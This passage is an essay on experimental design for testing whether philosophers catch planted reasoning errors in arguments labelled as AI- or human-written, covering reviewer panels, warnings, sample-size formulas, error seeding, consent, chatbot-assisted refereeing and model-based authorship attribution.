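If the experimenter had instead planted the premise that animals have no moral status, a philosopher's endorsement of the argument would not show whether she had checked it. Some philosophers believe this premise and others think it is plainly false, so she might have examined it carefully and agreed with it.

The argument about Ana avoids this problem because its premises are a definition and stipulations about an imaginary person. Nobody needs a theory of morality to judge whether the conclusion follows. Real arguments usually have contestable premises, but an author can often make the conclusion conditional on one of them. For example, the text can argue that anyone who accepts a certain principle must accept a duty to give to charity, rather than that we have this duty. A critic of the principle can then still endorse the argument.

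Even a flaw in the inference can turn out to be disputable. Take this argument:

1. If a person can prevent some serious harms at small total cost to herself, she ought to prevent them all.
2. Maya has received 200 charity appeals, and answering any one of them would prevent a serious harm at small cost to her.
3. So Maya ought to answer all 200.

This planted error may not show whether a reviewer checked the argument, because a reviewer could have endorsed it after supplying a missing step. If each appeal asks for £20, answering them all would cost £4,000, so the first premise doesn't seem to apply. But a defender could apply that premise to one appeal at a time, so that Maya ought to answer the first, ought to answer the second, and so on. The conclusion then follows if a person who ought to do each of several things ought to do all of them. Philosophers call this principle agglomeration,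 and they disagree about it.

A separate panel should therefore try to defend every flawed copy before the experiment begins. Five philosophers with different views on the topic could first read both copies and say which one fails and why. The experimenter would then show them the intended explanation of the flaw and ask for the best reply. If any panellist finds a reply that another accepts, the experimenter should drop the item. The panel would probably drop the argument about Maya and keep the one about Ana. It should also look for flaws in the clean copy that nobody planted.

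### What the human-authored control adds

Changing the label shows what philosophers do when they believe an AI wrote a text. It doesn't show whether real AI writing has some other quality, such as a tidy structure, that makes people less careful. To test that, the experimenter needs texts that people wrote, with the same kinds of error and the same set of labels.

Comparing how people judge AI and human texts can mislead if the texts' errors aren't matched. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), evaluators who were students or laypeople compared one AI-written text with one human-written text. About 54% preferred the human text and 25% the AI one. Those who thought the AI text was at least as good mistook its fabricated evidence for real research, while those who preferred the human text mistook its digressions and lack of reasoning for smooth logic.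 Both groups overlooked serious faults, but different ones, so the comparison can't show whether people check AI or human work more carefully. Putting the same quantifier shift in both texts would have made the test much fairer.

The control for Ana's argument should therefore have a flawed twin in which each of Ben's beliefs rests on the word of some teacher or other. The panel should also confirm that the two conclusions are about equally believable, so that belief bias doesn't favour one of them.

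The experimenter also has to know that a person wrote the control. Noichl found AI-generated text in some recent articles, so using recent articles is risky. Articles from before ChatGPT are safer, but reviewers may recognise them. The best solution is probably to pay philosophers to write new texts without AI in a supervised room. Entries to the *AI Philosophy Competition* could be useful as the AI arguments, because each came with a report of how the entrant produced it. Unpublished entries would be best, with the entrants' permission.

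### Requiring reviewers to name the flaw

A philosopher who rejects the flawed twin because she finds Ana's beliefs implausible hasn't caught the error. The experimenter should therefore count a detection only if the philosopher identifies the move from "each" to "one and the same". She doesn't need to use the term "quantifier shift". "Different beliefs could depend on different assumptions" would be enough, but "step 3 seems too quick" would not.

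Asking for flaws prompts people to look for them, which could change the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure. It is better to collect the verdict first. On the first page, the philosopher could indicate whether she would endorse the argument, with separate questions for whether the conclusion follows, whether she believes it and whether the piece deserves publication. After submitting these answers, she could no longer change them. On the next page, she would list every serious problem she noticed and the sentence where each occurs. She could also indicate there which steps she had worked through.

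From the second text onwards, however, she would expect the question about problems. The experimenter could save those questions until the end, but by then the philosopher might have forgotten what she noticed. A reasonable compromise is to ask after every text and analyse the first text separately, since it best shows how she reads when nothing has prompted her.

Two people who don't know which version a philosopher read should then compare her comments with the panel's list of acceptable explanations. They should apply the same list to comments on the clean copy, to allow for accidental matches.

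### Reviewers who know that there is a flaw

Suppose 30% of philosophers name the planted error when they read a text without being warned about it. The other 70% may not have looked for it, or may have looked and missed it. To find out which, the experimenter can tell another randomly chosen group that the text contains a serious error in its reasoning or its use of sources. If 75% of this group find the error, most philosophers evidently could have found it.

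| Invented result | Share of philosophers |
|---|---|
| Name the flaw without a warning | 30% |
| Name it only if warned | 45% |
| Don't name it even if warned | 25% |

On these figures, 45 of every 70 people who missed the flaw, or 64%, would have found it if they had been warned. This assumes that a warning never makes anyone worse at finding the flaw, which seems safe for a short argument. The calculation doesn't identify which people those are, because nobody reads the same text both with and without the warning.

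A warning also makes people readier to complain, and some might name the right flaw by listing everything they can think of. The experimenter can check this by giving the warned group sound texts too. To keep the warning true, the experimenter can say that at least one of the next four texts contains an error. If the warned group raises many more false alarms than the unwarned group, the experimenter can use d′ to work out how much of their success came from a lower threshold for complaining. Limiting each reader to two objections on texts that definitely contain a flaw would also discourage guessing.

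Some warned philosophers will miss the flaw because they don't consider it one. The panel should already have removed most such items. Showing participants the altered step at the end would identify any who still defend it, and the experimenter should count them separately.

Results from warned reviewers don't predict ordinary refereeing well, because referees don't usually know that a paper contains a serious error. The main experiment has a milder form of this problem, because half of its texts are flawed and people may search harder when they often find what they are looking for. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in a 2005 experiment in which participants searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners search bags. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

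It is unclear how far this applies to arguments. Philosophers may expect to find something wrong with almost anything they read, and those who receive no feedback learn how common the planted errors are only from the ones they notice. To test this, the experimenter could give an extra group eight texts, with an error planted in only one, chosen at random. If this group detects the error much less often than the main group does, the main experiment overstates how often reviewers would catch such errors where they are rare. If AI-written arguments often contain such errors, the main experiment may be closer to what a referee faces.

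### How many philosophers the experiment needs

Suppose the experimenter wants to be able to tell a detection rate of 60% from one of 40%. By convention, she accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (a two-sided test) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a difference of this size. The standard formula for the number of judgments in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

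where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p is their average. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, n comes to about 97, or 194 judgments in total. Only judgments of flawed texts count, since nobody can detect a planted error in a clean copy.

The formula assumes that the judgments are independent. If one philosopher judges four flawed texts, her results will tend to be similar, because some people are more careful than others. When the experimenter compares separate groups, such as warned and unwarned philosophers, she should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flawed texts per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With four flawed texts and a ρ of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6. Each group then needs about 156 judgments, which 39 philosophers could provide.

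This is a realistic number to recruit. Eight short texts would take between 40 minutes and two hours at the pace of the raters in the study by Cooper and colleagues.

The group in which each philosopher receives only one flawed text would need about 97 people for a comparison with another group of the same size, so it may be the first part a small project has to drop.

Comparing labels can take fewer people when each philosopher sees both labels, because her general carefulness affects both sides. But seeing both may reveal that the experiment is about AI. The experimenter could avoid this by showing each philosopher only one label, though this would require recruiting more people.

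Smaller effects need far larger samples. Telling 55% from 45% takes about 392 judgments per group, four times as many as detecting the 20-point difference. Testing whether a label changes the effect of polished prose by 20 points takes about as many judgments in total, because it requires four groups, each about twice as large as those needed for the simple 20-point comparison. Since Todasco and Cesare found only small effects of labels on fiction, a project with 80 philosophers could easily miss a real effect of the AI label. If it finds no effect, it should report the range of effects that its data allow rather than conclude that philosophers ignore who wrote an argument.

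The number of arguments matters as well as the number of philosophers. If 200 philosophers all read the same flawed argument, the result will be precise but may apply only to that argument. A study needs at least eight arguments, but it would be better to use 24 or more and give each philosopher eight at random. A mixed-effects logistic regression, which allows for variation among both philosophers and arguments, can then estimate how far the results would carry over to other arguments of the same kind.

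### Estimating how many natural flaws remain

Planted errors can also help to estimate how many natural flaws reviewers have missed. Programmers call this error seeding, and Litvak suggested something similar for AI reviewers. Suppose the experimenter plants 20 flaws in a set of longer AI-written papers, and reviewers find 8 of them. They also find 6 natural flaws, which the panel confirms. Since the reviewers found 40% of the planted flaws, they presumably found about 40% of the natural ones, so the papers originally contained about

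6 × 20 / 8 = 15

natural flaws, of which nine are still there.

This estimate is rough. With only 20 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 22% to 61%, which would put the number of natural flaws between 10 and 27. The true range is wider because chance also affects how many natural flaws the reviewers found.

As with Litvak's proposal, the more serious difficulty is that planted and natural flaws may not be equally easy to find. If reviewers find natural flaws only half as often, the papers contained about 30, not 15. The experimenter could test this with philosophers' abandoned drafts. If the same reviewers find 5 out of 20 known mistakes in those drafts, she should divide the number of natural flaws they found by 25% instead of 40%, which gives an estimate of 24. Even that may be too low, because the philosophers had eventually noticed these mistakes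 themselves.

Error seeding suits whole papers better than the short arguments in the main experiment. A panel can be fairly sure that a three-step argument has no natural flaws, and an argument that does have one can't be used as a clean copy.

### Getting consent without revealing the test

Researchers normally have to tell people what an experiment involves before they agree to take part. But a philosopher who knows she is about to receive a flawed argument will read it differently, as some *BMJ* reviewers did when they guessed that someone had tampered with a paper.

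Forensic laboratories face the same conflict when they test their analysts. The Houston Forensic Science Center, for example, mixes made-up cases into ordinary casework. Its analysts know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. The surgeons in Leopold's experiment gave similar consent.

Philosophers could join a reading panel on the same terms, agreeing to assess short arguments over the next year after being warned that a few might contain deliberate errors or incomplete information about their origin. The experimenter would mix the test arguments with ordinary ones and send them months later, when most people have stopped thinking about the warning. Everyone would have received the warning, so it couldn't explain differences between the groups. But it might make the whole panel more careful than usual, and the experiment would then overstate how well philosophers check arguments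 in everyday work. People who refuse to be tested might also be less careful than those who agree.

The labels raise a separate problem, because half of them would be false if an AI wrote every argument. The experimenter can reduce the deception by using arguments that an AI drafted and a philosopher then revised sentence by sentence. One label would say that an AI system drafted the argument, and the other that a philosopher revised it. Both would be true, though each would leave out the other contributor. This contrast is weaker than the one between "AI" and "philosopher", so the effect would probably be smaller and the experiment would need more people.

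Afterwards, the experimenter should tell every participant which texts were flawed and explain the errors, so that nobody cites a misreported source. Participants should then be free to withdraw their data. Unlike the hoaxers, the experimenter should not submit the flawed texts to real journals, because that takes up the time of editors and referees who never agreed to help.

### When reviewers ask an AI to check

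A philosopher could paste the argument into a chatbot and report whatever it finds. The errors she reports would measure the AI's checking instead of her own. Some referees already do this. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* describes a doctoral student who received a detailed and fairly positive report that AI detectors identified as AI-written. Oxford's policy forbids reviewers to upload manuscripts, and Elsevier's forbids any use of AI in the assessment, but editors can do little to enforce either rule.

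Opinions differ on how much such a check is worth in philosophy. One commenter gave a draft to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it publishable after minor revisions. The model had missed an inference that depended on a questionable assumption, and the author learned of the problem only from a colleague. This was a single draft, and newer models have since replaced that one. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg 2026) quotes a more recent study of quantitative social science, which found AI reviews better than those by well-paid human experts on every measure it used. A model would probably catch the quantifier shift in the argument about Ana at once.

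The simplest solution is to have philosophers read the texts in a supervised session without internet access. Items that test whether they look up sources would need a separate session, in which the experimenter provides the cited works and records which ones each person opens.

The experimenter could also make AI assistance part of the design. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, suggests that journals randomly vary which reviewers receive an AI's assessment and compare how often the reviewers disagree. This wouldn't require knowing any manuscript's true quality. Gans worries that two reviewers who read the same assessment may share its blind spots, and argues that giving it to only one of them can work better.

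Planted errors would directly test whether philosophers who see the same AI assessment miss the same flaws. Suppose two philosophers each miss half of the flaws without the assessment, independently of each other, so together they miss 25%. With it, each misses only 30%, but they miss the same ones, so together they also miss 30%. An experimenter who looked only at individual detection rates would recommend giving the assessment to both, even though the pair would then miss more flaws.

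### When a model can name the author

A reviewer may now be able to use a language model to find out who wrote a text, even when the author's name is hidden. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single text and asked who or what had written it, with no web access or list of candidates. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly classified all of the fully human prose and 96.5% of the fully AI-written prose. It also identified at least one author of 46% of new research papers on language processing.

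A philosopher who asked such a model about the experiment's texts could therefore discover that a label was false. Having a person rewrite the AI's argument may not prevent this. When people had retold an AI's stories in their own words, the model still attributed the ideas to an AI 98% of the time. The result may not hold for philosophy, because stories leave more room for characteristic choices than a three-step argument does. Still, the experimenter should test every text on current models before using it.

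For the human-authored controls, the experimenter can choose writers who are unfamiliar to the models. Desai and colleagues found that a model's rating of its familiarity with a writer predicted whether it could identify them from their text. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 78% of public reviews by people it rated as very familiar, but fewer than 2% of texts by those it rated as completely unfamiliar. She could have the models rate each candidate by name and recruit the unfamiliar ones. These writers would mostly have published little, so the panel would have to make sure that their arguments were as good as the AI's.

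Reviewers can also guess who wrote a philosophy paper without a model's help. A commenter on Weinberg's post says that he can often tell from the topic and style, and that blind review already depends partly on referees choosing not to find out. Guesses about whether an AI wrote a paper are less reliable. Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* quotes a professor who was completely convinced after 20 minutes that an AI had written most of a submission, although the editor disagreed. The post advises referees who suspect AI writing to stop and contact the editor, because their suspicion may make them too harsh.

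The experimenter should ask philosophers at the end who they think wrote each text. The main analysis should keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who disbelieved the label, because leaving them out could bias the result. A philosopher who finds a quantifier shift in a text labelled as human may conclude from the error that an AI wrote it. Excluding her would remove a successful detection and make philosophers who saw the human label look less careful than they were.

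The same models can also identify anonymous reviewers from their writing, and few philosophers will volunteer if colleagues might learn that they endorsed an invalid argument. Hal Daumé, who helped run the 2020 ICML machine learning conference, tested the models on 15,136 reviews from it that had never been public. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer for 55% of them. Short comments are probably safer. In another set, the model identified the writer of 68% of standard reviews but only 31% of the much shorter summaries by senior reviewers, though just two people had written all the summaries. The experimenter should publish the verdicts and the coded objections, and let outside researchers who want to check the data read the comments only under a confidentiality agreement.
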